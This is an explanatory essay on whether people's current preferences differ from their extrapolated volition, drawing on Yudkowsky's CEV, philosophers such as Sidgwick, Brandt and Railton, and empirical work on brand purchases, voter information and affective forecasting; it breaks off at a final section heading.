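# Do people's current preferences differ from what they would want with more knowledge, more thought and more self-control?

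## What extrapolated volition is and how preferences could differ from it

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the person they wish to be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what a very powerful machine should aim at if its makers wanted it to help people. The idea is older than the term. Philosophers have used similar ideas to define what is good for a person, and economists use them to identify when a shopper or saver has made a mistake. In all these uses, people's current preferences, meaning what they now choose or say they want, may differ, perhaps predictably, from what they would want if they saw things more clearly.

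In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that it is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for, but it would be odd to call that help. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, although his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

The essay gives four reasons why handing Fred box A would be wrong. First, he would be happier with box B. Second, he would predictably regret getting A but not B. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. Fourth, he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These are different tests, even though they all agree in Fred's case. Someone who takes up a drug may be happy with the choice ever after and never regret it, although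 he would have refused the first dose had he understood what it would do to him. His choice passes the first two tests but fails the fourth. "What he would want if he knew more" is the fourth test, though Yudkowsky also relies on predicted regret in several places.

None of the four settles what the friend should do, because working out what someone would want is separate from deciding whether to act on it. The friend might advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes, or quietly move the diamond into A. He might also let Fred get it wrong, so that Fred chooses more carefully next time.

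### Three corrections

Yudkowsky admits that the essay's definition is poetic. Three of its clauses concern a single person: what we would wish if we "knew more", "thought faster" and "were more the people we wished we were". Each clause corresponds to a familiar human defect.

"Knew more" corrects for ignorance, as in the example of Fred and the boxes, where learning one fact reverses his choice. "Thought faster" corrects for slow or limited thinking. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, he would predictably see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear, using only what he already knows about ropes. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to cover thinking more cleverly as well as thinking for longer.

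The third clause is harder to pin down. Its nearest everyday counterpart is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting intentionally against one's own better judgement. A man who has resolved to stop at two drinks and orders a third is akratic. Yudkowsky's own example is different. Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes one day to be free of it. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The drinker knows he is breaking his resolution and needs only more self-control, whereas Fred has hidden the conflict from himself and would need different feelings.

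So the clause covers akrasia and much more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page from an online reference work on AI alignment, restates the three corrections as more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater "reflectivity", meaning better self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. It adds the caveat that more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which other parts. Most people would think the answer obvious for the third drink, but it is less obvious for, say, a man who wishes he did not love someone his family disapproves of.

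Thaler and Sunstein drew up almost the same list a year before Yudkowsky's essay. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they defended policies, in settings such as canteens and pension plans, that steer people towards better choices while leaving every option open. They said people choose badly when they would change the choice given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". They were arguing against economists' habit of inferring a person's welfare from what the person buys or does, known as revealed preference. They later added full attention to the list, so Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, count four limitations: of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. Attention can be treated as part of thinking.

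The two lists differ in their third item. Thaler and Sunstein's "willpower" would help the drinker but would not change Fred's hatred. Their first two items are also more demanding, since complete information and unlimited ability go far beyond one fact about a box or one extra week of thought.

Philosophers had proposed similar ideas earlier. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considered defining a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt, in a 1979 book, called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. Sennett explains and attacks the book in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, identified a person's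 good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person, usually called an "ideal advisor", would want the actual person to want. Loeb (1995) discusses such views as full-information theories.

That name fits because these theories rely mainly on the first two corrections, more knowledge and more thought, and give willpower little separate treatment. Sennett shows the problem this creates for Brandt. A compulsive eater may know all the dangers, contemplate them vividly and often, and still crave food as much as before. By Brandt's test his craving is rational, because knowing the facts did not remove it. Brandt accepted that some firmly learned desires would count as rational in this way. If we think the eater is still not doing what he really wants, then something besides knowledge and reasoning needs correcting.

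### Choices, statements and wants about wants

To say what the eater "really wants", we have to separate several senses of "want". Judged by what he does, he wants to eat. He may say that he wants to lose weight. He may also have a want about his own wants, such as wishing that he did not crave food at all. Yudkowsky means this last kind when he writes that we may want things we don't want to want.

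Choices and statements are both current preferences, and they can conflict. Neither is the better guide in general. The eater's statement isn't swayed by the food in front of him, so it may be closer to his considered view. But it is easy to say you want something, and people tend to claim the wants that sound good. Wants about wants are also current preferences, which gives the third clause something to work from. If Fred already has a standard of good character that his hatred violates, an extrapolator, meaning whoever works out another person's extrapolated volition, need not bring in a standard from outside.

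A person's wish to be rid of a desire need not always override the desire itself. They may have picked up that wish from a bullying parent or a passing fashion, and might drop it and keep the desire after thinking it over. Yudkowsky allows for this when he refers to things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more and thought faster. Wishes about oneself need to be corrected for more knowledge and more thought as much as the wish for a box does.

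### The gap written out

Some notation helps to keep these pieces apart. Suppose that what a person chooses in a given situation depends on four things:

- *V*, their values: what they want for its own sake, including what they want themselves to be like.
- *K*, their knowledge of the facts.
- *T*, their thinking: how far they work out what their values and knowledge imply.
- *W*, their willpower: how reliably they act on the result.

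Write the current choice as *C*(*V*, *K*, *T*, *W*). Now improve the last three, mark the improved versions with a star, and leave the values alone. The extrapolated choice is *C*(*V*, *K*\*, *T*\*, *W*\*), and the gap is the difference between the two:

Δ = *C*(*V*, *K*\*, *T*\*, *W*\*) − *C*(*V*, *K*, *T*, *W*)

If the choice is an amount, such as the share of a salary that someone saves, the subtraction uses the amounts themselves. If it is between two options, we can score one as 1 and the other as 0. With box B scored as 1, Fred's gap is 1 − 0 = 1, and the change in *K* accounts for all of it.

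The effects of more knowledge, more thought and more self-control usually cannot be separated so cleanly. For example, a man with undiagnosed diabetes might eat cake every evening. Learning the diagnosis would not stop him if he could not resist cake, and more self-control would not stop him if he knew of no reason to stop. He would change his behaviour only if he had both, and if he gained one after the other, the second would appear to cause the whole change. So when an experiment gives people information and finds no change in their behaviour, it has not shown that their ignorance was harmless.

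The improvements to a person's knowledge, thought and self-control also need to be specified. "Knows more" could mean knowing one more fact or every fact there is, and "thought more" could mean thinking for another week or another thousand years. Philosophers call the chosen set of improvements an idealization. Different idealizations can give different answers for the same person, and a small improvement does not necessarily bring someone closer to what they would want after a large one. A patient who reads only about a drug's side effects may refuse it, even though she would take it if she fully understood it. Yudkowsky makes a related point with a joke about a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and then decodes the waving of the leaves, which would not be extrapolating Fred's volition even if someone called it that.

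### When a gap is systematic

Everyone knows that people make mistakes, so the more interesting claim is that current preferences depart from extrapolated volition in a predictable direction. The difference is systematic if the average of Δ, over many people or over many occasions for one person, is well away from zero. If the individual gaps fall on both sides of zero and cancel out, people are making random errors, however large or frequent.

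Fred's mistake is random in this sense. Suppose a hundred people each face a pair of boxes, and a coin toss decides where each diamond goes. About fifty will guess wrong. About twenty-five of them will ask for A when the diamond is in B, which gives a gap of +1, and about twenty-five will do the reverse, which gives −1. The average gap is therefore about zero, even though half the people are wrong. A helper who can see into the boxes can still correct each of them, but a helper who knows only that people don't know where the diamonds are can't, because that ignorance doesn't push anyone towards A or B.

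Retirement saving looks different because people's errors may run mostly one way. Thaler and Sunstein describe American employers' 401(k) savings plans, which employees traditionally joined by filling in a form. Some companies began enrolling everyone automatically and letting people opt out. In one study they cite, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Thaler and Sunstein believe that most employees would want to be in the plan if they took the time to think about it and did not lose the form. If they are right, the old arrangement left out people who would have wanted to join, while few people joined by accident.

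The jump in enrolment does not prove this on its own, because inertia could keep people in a plan as easily as it keeps them out. Thaler and Sunstein report two facts that are better evidence. Where the employer matches contributions, most employees eventually join even when they have to apply. And when employers made people choose, with no default, more enrolled than under the opt-in rule but fewer than under automatic enrolment. The opt-in figure therefore probably understates how many employees want to save, and the automatic figure may overstate it. Thaler and Sunstein concede that some people who are very short of cash may be worse off enrolled. With more thought, those people would want to save no more than they do now, or even less.

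Gaps can also be widespread without sharing a direction. In another study from the same article, by Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler, employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was their own, and the other two matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only a fifth preferred their own to the median, which suggests that many would have chosen differently if they had seen the likely outcomes first. But some employees' portfolios were riskier than the median and others' were safer, so advising everyone to take more risk, or everyone to take less, would not help them all.

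### Holding values fixed

Writing the gap Δ with the same *V* on both sides assumes that someone could improve a person's knowledge, thinking and willpower without changing their values. Without that assumption, Δ would combine the correction of errors with the replacement of the person's aims, and only correcting errors is plausibly a service to the person as they are.

The assumption is harmless in the example of the boxes. Fred wants box A only as a means to the diamond, so learning where the diamond is changes which box he wants but not his goal. Much practical advice also concerns means rather than ends, and so does much of what economists call a mistake.

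In other cases, knowledge and desires are harder to separate. Sennett explains that Brandt aimed his cognitive psychotherapy at intrinsic desires, the ones people have for things in themselves, so his theory would be pointless if facts could alter only preferences about means. He thought that vivid knowledge could extinguish some intrinsic desires and produce others. On that view, *V* is partly a product of *K*, and an extrapolator who changes *K* will also change *V*. Railton likewise remarks that desires and beliefs appear to vary together. He hopes that a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire, could lead to the fully informed person, but he calls it "a big 'if'" whether the order of the changes matters. If it does, the same person could end up with different desires after learning the same facts, and there would be no single extrapolated choice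 to compare with the current one.

Sidgwick saw a version of this danger and guarded against it in his definition. Some ways of living change what a man is able to desire. He may come to prefer his lesser good to his greater and live out his life as a contented pig, without regrets, so asking him later whether he is satisfied would be no use. Sidgwick therefore asked what the man would desire now, before any of this has happened, if he could foresee and fully imagine each of the lives open to him. This protects the definition from changes in desire that come with living a life, but less well from changes that come with imagining it, since a man who has vividly pictured every life open to him may no longer care about quite the same things.

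The third clause raises a further difficulty, because removing Fred's hatred of Steve changes what Fred wants, which is hard to describe as giving him more willpower. The notation can accommodate the case only by treating Fred's wish to be free of hatred as part of *V* and the hatred as an obstacle to it, and someone has to decide which is which. Infante and colleagues raise a more general doubt about preference purification, the attempt by economists to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. They argue that there may be no stable and coherent preferences underneath the errors, so in some choices *V* might have no definite content. Experiments can help show how far people's values stay the same when their knowledge, thinking and self-control improve, and the answer may differ between choices about pensions and choices about murder.

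### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses three rough terms, which he calls ad hoc, for different ways an extrapolation can become doubtful.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. The person's actual decision is at "ground zero". Fred's volition for box B is a short distance away, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before his volition became obvious to him. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example of great distance is a hunter-gatherer Fred who has never heard of artificial intelligence and is asked what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of schooling to answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become.

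*Spread* is unpredictability in the result. A person may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that no one can find out or compute. The extrapolated choice is then a range of possible answers, each with a probability, and an extrapolator who reports only one of them as the answer is guessing.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, a person might not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but complain indignantly that he wanted one if he didn't. His reactions may be perfectly predictable, so muddle can occur without spread. Neither giving him a banana nor withholding it would satisfy him, and more information about bananas would not help.

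The three can also occur in other combinations. A person's extrapolated volition can be clear on what to avoid but unclear on what to build. Hunter-gatherer Fred's views on AI code are distant and widely spread, since Yudkowsky expects that slightly different educations would lead him to write different programs. Yet Fred would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, and that wish is close and firm even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

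Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends the idea from one person to humankind. It is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act, under various safeguards, on humankind's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree. It adds the clause "had grown up farther together", so that the extrapolation includes what people would learn from one another. It also needs some way of weighing conflicting wishes, and Yudkowsky doesn't intend a majority vote, since a strong and clear wish of a tenth of humanity might outweigh a faint and muddled one of six tenths. Arbital gives the example of people who nearly all want not to be turned into paperclips but never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Whether people's extrapolated wishes agree is a separate question from whether those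 wishes differ from their current preferences, because everyone's might differ a great deal and still leave people as divided as before.

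## Correcting for missing knowledge and poor foresight

To correct a choice for ignorance, an extrapolator separates the person's beliefs from their wants, replaces any false beliefs, supplies any missing ones, and works out what the person would then choose with the same wants. This is quick in Fred's case, because one fact about the boxes changes *K* to *K*\* and leaves *V* unchanged.

Beliefs are harder to separate from wants when we can see only what people choose. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) starts with two packets of aspirin that the American pharmacy chain CVS sold in 2013. A hundred tablets of Bayer cost $6.29 and a hundred of the chain's own brand cost $1.99, with the same dosage, directions and active ingredient. Suppose a woman buys the Bayer. If she thinks it works better, and all she wants is cheap relief, she would switch to the cheaper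 packet once her belief was corrected. But she might make the same purchase knowing that the tablets are equivalent, and pay the extra $4.30 because she finds the familiar brand comforting. In that case she has no mistaken belief to correct.

In both versions of the story, the aspirin is only a means, as box A was for Fred. The correction is less clear when a fact changes the end itself. Suppose a man who loves veal watches a film about how some farmers raise calves. He learns nothing about how veal tastes or how nourishing it is, yet the next plate disgusts him. Perhaps he always cared about animals' suffering and hadn't known that producing veal could cause it, or perhaps the film gave him a new aversion.

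We could ask him before the film whether he would still want veal if farmers treated calves that way. If he says no, he has only learned from the film that his own condition for refusing veal holds, and his new choice corrects the old one. If he says yes and the film changes his mind anyway, the reason is less clear. He may have failed to imagine the calves properly when he answered, or the film may have affected him in a way that has little to do with knowledge. Such problems can arise with a single fact, and critics of full-information accounts argue that they become much worse when a person has to learn everything at once.

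### What pharmacists buy for their own headaches

Because researchers can't observe a shopper's thoughts, one approach is to study people who know more about painkillers and probably want the same thing from them. Bronnenberg and colleagues matched American households' recorded purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the main shopper's knowledge, field of study and occupation. On average, respondents could name the active ingredient in 59 per cent of the branded headache remedies they were asked about, compared with 85 per cent for registered nurses, 89 per cent for pharmacists and 90 per cent for doctors.

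The average household bought a national brand 26 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for pharmacists. The pharmacists' figure may overstate their taste for brands, since other members of the household sometimes do the shopping and shops sometimes run out of the cheaper version. Pharmacists who lived alone bought a national brand 5 per cent of the time, though there were only 22 of them.

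Pharmacists differ from other people in more than their knowledge of aspirin, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases in the same retail chain, local market and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Nurses bought more store-brand remedies than lawyers, who had more schooling and higher incomes. Knowing the active ingredients also predicted buying the store brand, but this is weaker evidence than occupation, because thrifty people may both buy cheap tablets and read the labels, whereas few people become pharmacists out of thrift.

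Health professionals seem to choose differently here mostly because they know more. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and thought store brands just as safe, occupation and a college education made little difference. Health professionals were also no more likely than other shoppers to buy store-brand salt or sugar, though we would expect them to be if the profession simply attracted frugal people.

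The study's model shows how such a comparison can reveal the direction of a mistake. Let *p* be the extra price of the brand, *v* the extra value it really has for the shopper, and *u* the extra value that a completely uninformed shopper sees in it. A shopper's information, λ, runs from 0 to 1, and the perceived value of the brand is

λ*v* + (1 − λ)*u*

The shopper buys the brand when this is more than *p*, which is $4.30 at the aspirin prices. The other figures here are invented. Suppose the brand is really worth an extra $1 to everyone but looks worth an extra $6 to the uninformed. A shopper with λ = 0.2 values it at an extra $5 and buys Bayer, while a shopper with λ = 0.8 values it at an extra $2 and does not. The less informed shopper pays $4.30 more for a brand worth only $1 more to her, so she is $3.30 worse off. If experts bought Bayer more often than other people, the same reasoning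 would suggest that uninformed shoppers were buying too little of it.

This comparison depends on *v* being the same for experts and everyone else. Bronnenberg and colleagues suspect that doctors, if anything, care more than others about high-quality medicine, which would mean the comparison understates the mistake. They also point out that a pharmacist knows which facts matter and how to choose a medicine, so the 15 points measure expertise in a broad sense, part of which is better thinking rather than more knowledge.

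Placebo effects raise a deeper problem, because becoming informed could leave a buyer worse off. If believing in Bayer makes it work better, a woman who learns that the store brand is the same drug saves $4.30 but loses some relief. With that knowledge, she would choose the store brand for herself. But Railton's ideal advisor is her fully informed self considering what her actual, uninformed self should want. That advisor might well tell her to keep buying Bayer, and might prefer that she not learn the two are the same.

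The gap is also much smaller for most other groceries. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average. People who know food well will often pay extra for a brand, so a helper who switched everyone's shopping to store brands would make many people worse off. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone shopped for headache remedies as doctors and pharmacists do, at current prices, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4 per cent of their spending on them. The estimated gain for food and drink other than basic staples is below 1 per cent.

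### Simulating a better-informed public

There is no equivalent of the pharmacist for politics, because people who know a lot about it still want different things. What political scientists can do is compare well-informed and poorly informed people who otherwise resemble each other, and predict what the poorly informed would think if they knew more. They call the predicted opinions "enlightened preferences". A simple version of the calculation fits this equation to the answers in an opinion survey:

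support = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *d*(*K* × *X*)

*K* is a person's score on a political quiz, scaled from 0 to 1, and *X* stands for characteristics such as income, age and sex. The last term, called an interaction, allows the same knowledge to shift different people's opinions in different directions. For example, learning who gains from a tax cut might make a poor voter like it less and a rich voter like it more. Once researchers have estimated *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, they keep each respondent's *X*, set *K* to 1 and calculate the opinion the equation predicts. The average of these predictions is the simulated view of a fully informed public.

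Suppose that 75 per cent of people are uninformed, and that 60 per cent of the uninformed and 40 per cent of the informed support a policy. Actual support is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent. If the two groups are alike in every other way, simulated support with everyone informed is 40 per cent, so lack of information raises support by 15 points.

But the same figures could arise even if knowledge had no effect. Suppose that 70 per cent of poorer people and 30 per cent of richer people support the policy, whatever they know about it, and that richer people make up three quarters of the informed but only a quarter of the uninformed. Support is then 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 per cent among the informed and 60 per cent among the uninformed, as before. A researcher who leaves wealth out of *X* will wrongly report a 15-point effect of ignorance. With wealth included, simulated support stays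 at 55 per cent.

Larry Bartels did an analysis of this kind in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He later explained in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate* that he had compared well-informed and less-informed voters with similar characteristics. On average, an individual voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but not all. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

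Most of the error looks random, but a smaller part looks systematic, and that part is more than enough to decide a close election.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the same idea to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that opinion surveys often misrepresent what different parts of society would want if they knew more, because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. When one group answers from knowledge and another mostly guesses, even the overall percentage reflects the first group's interests better than the second's.

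The main weakness of these studies is that *X* may leave out traits that affect both what people learn and what they think. A survey may record income and education but miss how far someone trusts the government or how much they enjoy an argument, and either trait could have both effects. People's preferences may also affect what they learn. Someone who already hates a policy has more reason to read about it, just as a thrifty shopper has more reason to read labels. A regression can't adjust for differences that nobody measured, and the resulting error could make the effect of ignorance look larger or smaller than it is.

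*K* is also open to question, since "fully informed" here means getting top marks on a short quiz. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, argues that general political knowledge is a poor guide to whether someone knows the particular facts that matter to a decision. A person might name every senator and still not know whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes on foreign aid. Gilens found that such specific facts significantly influenced people's political judgements, beyond what the general measures picked up. The simulations may therefore have missed some of the effects of ignorance and wrongly included effects of other things.

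### Telling people the facts

Some of Gilens's evidence came from experiments that randomly chose who was told a fact. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so unmeasured differences are no longer a concern. But the correction is much narrower, because people learn only one fact, usually in a few minutes and from a stranger.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in Saudi Arabia, in an experiment that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) summarises and reanalyses. They found that most men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers corrected this belief for a random half of 500 men. At the end of the session, each man could sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus. Of the men who received the correction, 32 per cent chose the service, compared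 with 23.5 per cent of the others. If the correction had no effect, a difference of that size would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

This looks like a correction about means rather than ends. The men already approved of women working, and they learned that acting on that view would bring less disapproval than they had feared. Still, roughly two thirds of the men who received the correction took the cash, and the experiment shows only what husbands would choose with better information, not what their wives would choose.

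In other experiments, people learn the facts and carry on as before. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025) describes one in which full information about an environmental law raised people's knowledge scores by about one correct answer but changed neither their attitudes nor their behaviour. The estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the lack of change. Even among people who received no information, those who knew more about the law thought and acted much like those who knew less. Bronnenberg and colleagues mention an older study by Cox, Coney and Ruppe, in which telling people that painkillers had similar active ingredients had no discernible effect on which ones they picked.

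*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) reports an experiment that gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. Their attitudes to immigration changed little. One explanation, for which the paper found suggestive evidence, is that people instead changed their view of which characteristics they found acceptable in immigrants. For example, someone who objected to immigrants because of welfare use might learn that his figure was wrong, then decide that welfare use was never the right standard.

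An extrapolator could read this response in two ways. The false belief may have been only an excuse for an attitude that rested on something else, in which case correcting the belief should leave the man's choice unchanged. Or he may have cared about welfare and changed his standards because he didn't like admitting he was wrong. In that case, more knowledge doesn't close the gap because he also lacks self-knowledge, which Arbital lists as a separate correction. The two readings give different answers about what he would want, and we can't tell from the experiment which is true of any particular person.

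Which fact people receive also matters. The newsletter Slow Boring describes a review by the political scientist Emily Thorson, which found that in most studies, correcting people's views about a policy's outcomes did not change their attitudes. The newsletter contrasts this with telling people what share of the budget goes on something, which is close to one of the facts Gilens studied. People can look up a budget share, which may make it harder to dispute than a claim about what a policy will do.

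More recent researchers are less pessimistic about the effect of facts. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) notes that the classic literature emphasised motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. It cites newer studies in which people usually update towards the evidence, including on policies, conspiracy theories and candidates. But its title refers only to Republicans' beliefs about elections. A change in belief shows that the new information was accepted, but not that people would then decide differently.

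Information sometimes changes people's preferences in opposite directions. The OECD working paper *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* pools experiments in which researchers told people about inequality, and finds a small average effect on support for redistribution. When people learned where they stood in the income distribution, those who had overestimated their position wanted more redistribution, and those who had underestimated it wanted less. Both changes were small on average, but because they offset each other, the overall average understates how much ignorance affected people's preferences. Deliberative polls give people facts and have them discuss the issue, so they test the effect of better thinking as well as better knowledge.

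### Predicting one's own feelings

A person can know all the facts about two jobs and still not know how it will feel to do them. Sidgwick's definition of a person's good requires accurate foresight of this kind. So does a definition by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, quoted in Althaus's later book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. In her definition, perfect information includes what people would know "in retrospect" if they could live out each choice before making it.

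Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. In a typical study, they ask people how happy they would be some time after an event, and then ask how happy they are when that time comes. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues published six of these studies in 1998, on events such as romantic break-ups, tenure decisions and elections. They found that people tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect them, a tendency known as the impact bias.

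In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues converted the results of these and many other studies to a common scale, Hedges's *g*, which expresses the gap between predicted and actual feelings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In five of the six original studies, people overestimated their feelings by between 0.46 and 1.06, and in the sixth they were about right.

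Psychologists give two main explanations for why people overestimate how much events will affect their happiness. The first, focalism, is that people imagining an event concentrate on it and forget what else will be going on. College football fans, for example, overestimated how much a win or defeat would affect their happiness, but did so less after thinking about what else they would be doing afterwards. The second is that people underestimate how well they will cope. If either explanation is right, we would expect people to put too much effort into getting good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, because they try harder when they expect stronger feelings.

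But Levine and colleagues argue that part of the bias comes from how psychologists ask the question. After someone has imagined failing an exam, "how will you feel in general?" sounds like a question about failing the exam. Weeks later, the researcher asks how the person feels in general without mentioning the exam, so the prediction and the report are about different things. In one of their studies, 63 per cent of students misread the usual question in this way. When the researchers made its meaning clearer, 39 per cent misread it, and students predicted much milder unhappiness about a poor grade.

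However, the misreading explains little of the difference in predictions. Predicted happiness was about 1.5 points higher with the clearer question, but in the study's own analysis only 0.14 of those points came through how students said they had interpreted it. The clearer question may also have worked partly by reducing focalism, since it could have reminded students that a week contains other things besides a grade.

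Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average people overestimated their feelings by *g* = 0.55. The results depended heavily on what researchers asked and when:

| How researchers later asked about feelings | Average overestimate (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| In general, straight after the event | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
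| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, straight away | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

The overall figure of 0.55 therefore isn't much use to an extrapolator, because it averages a large error with several that may be close to zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, criticizes such averages more generally, partly because they almost always include badly designed studies, and suggests treating them only as "evidence that there are numbers". The contrast within the table is more informative. People seem to be good at predicting how an event will feel when they are attending to it, but bad at predicting how much it will affect the rest of their lives.

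Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the person wants. In a diary study that Levine and colleagues describe, people's everyday moods were no worse a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than a few months before. Yet when researchers asked the same people about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Someone who would give a great deal to prevent a bereavement is not necessarily overestimating its effect on her everyday mood. She may care about the grief itself, or about the person who would die. Correcting her forecast of her average mood would then change her choice only if the extrapolator had assumed that she cared about her average mood.

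Events like elections and break-ups are also rare, and most decisions concern smaller things. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 people in Australia predict their feelings for the next day and the next week on scales from 0 to 100, then asked them up to nine times a day how they felt. Predictions for the next day were close. People overestimated good feelings by 2 or 3 points. They overestimated bad feelings by nearly 6 points compared with their ratings during the day, but did not overestimate them compared with their summary that evening.

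They were worse at predicting how they would feel over a whole week. On average, they predicted bad feelings of about 40 out of 100 before the week began, reported about 24 during it, and remembered about 32 at the end. The forecast was therefore too high by 8 points compared with memory and by 16 compared with experience. Moeck and colleagues recommend using ratings made at the time to find out what an experience was like, since memory is biased. A person deciding whether to repeat a holiday might reasonably care about the memories too.

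In another study, the same team asked 69 people in the United States every morning for two weeks what they were least looking forward to that day. These events turned out slightly less unpleasant than people expected, by 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People were also generally right about which days and events would be worse than usual. Someone who overestimates the unpleasantness of a dental visit and a tax return by the same amount will still rank them correctly, which is enough for many choices. The error matters more when people weigh a feeling against something else, such as money or time.

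*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* describes the findings in this field as inconsistent, with studies that show overestimates, underestimates and accurate predictions. That seems fair for affective forecasting as a whole. But the large errors come mainly from asking people how one striking event will affect their general mood some time later, so correction has the best support for decisions that depend on such predictions.

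### Expecting to stay the same

Another kind of poor foresight concerns tastes. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) defines projection bias, a term from George Loewenstein and colleagues, as exaggerating how far one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. We can write it as a weighted average. If α measures the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1, then

predicted value = (1 − α) × value later + α × value now

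When α is 0, a person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and when it is 1, she assumes they won't change. In an invented example, a hungry shopper would pay £10 for a lasagne now but will value it at £4 on Thursday, when she plans to eat it. If α is 0.5, she predicts that she will value it at £7, so she buys it for £6 and regrets it on Thursday. Another shopper, who has just eaten a large lunch and would pay nothing for a lasagne now, predicts a value of £2 for the same Thursday meal and turns it down even at £3.

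The bias therefore pushes people in different directions depending on their state when they choose, and it might nearly cancel out across hungry and full shoppers. But unlike the error in a guess about two boxes, it is predictable if you know the shopper's state. A friend who knows that a shopper skipped lunch can tell which way to correct her. The Happier Lives Institute lists a related error, the empathy gap, in which people mispredict how they will behave in a different mental state. Experiments in which hungry and full people choose next week's snack examine both errors, though temptation also plays a part.

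Permanent changes in taste are harder to correct for than temporary states such as hunger. A student who expects to love nightclubs at sixty is probably wrong, and telling her so corrects her belief. But she still has to decide how much weight she should give now to her future tastes. She might save for the quiet garden she will want later, or leave her older self to provide for it. Both choices are consistent with an accurate forecast, so more knowledge alone doesn't determine which she should make.

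### How large the gap is and which way it runs

The effects are easiest to compare when people choose between two options. Expertise changes purchases of headache remedies by about 15 percentage points, correcting one belief changed Saudi husbands' choices by 8.5 points, and simulated knowledge changes the vote for a sitting president by about 5 points. Information about the environmental law had no detectable effect. None of these people knew nearly everything relevant, so a larger improvement in knowledge might give a different result. But with improvements of the size tested so far, most people still make the same choice.

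Ignorance does not shift people's preferences in any one general direction. A predictable gap between current and informed preferences seems to require many people to be wrong in the same direction about something their choice depends on, and we can often see why they would be. Saudi men, for example, could not easily observe what other men privately thought. Bronnenberg and colleagues found suggestive evidence that information changes purchases of health products more in categories with heavier advertising, as we would expect if advertisers had given shoppers the same false impression. Where people's mistakes have no common source, as with their guesses about their own place in the income distribution, an extrapolator has to find out what each person believes before knowing which way to correct them.

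## Whether a fully informed version of a person can be consulted

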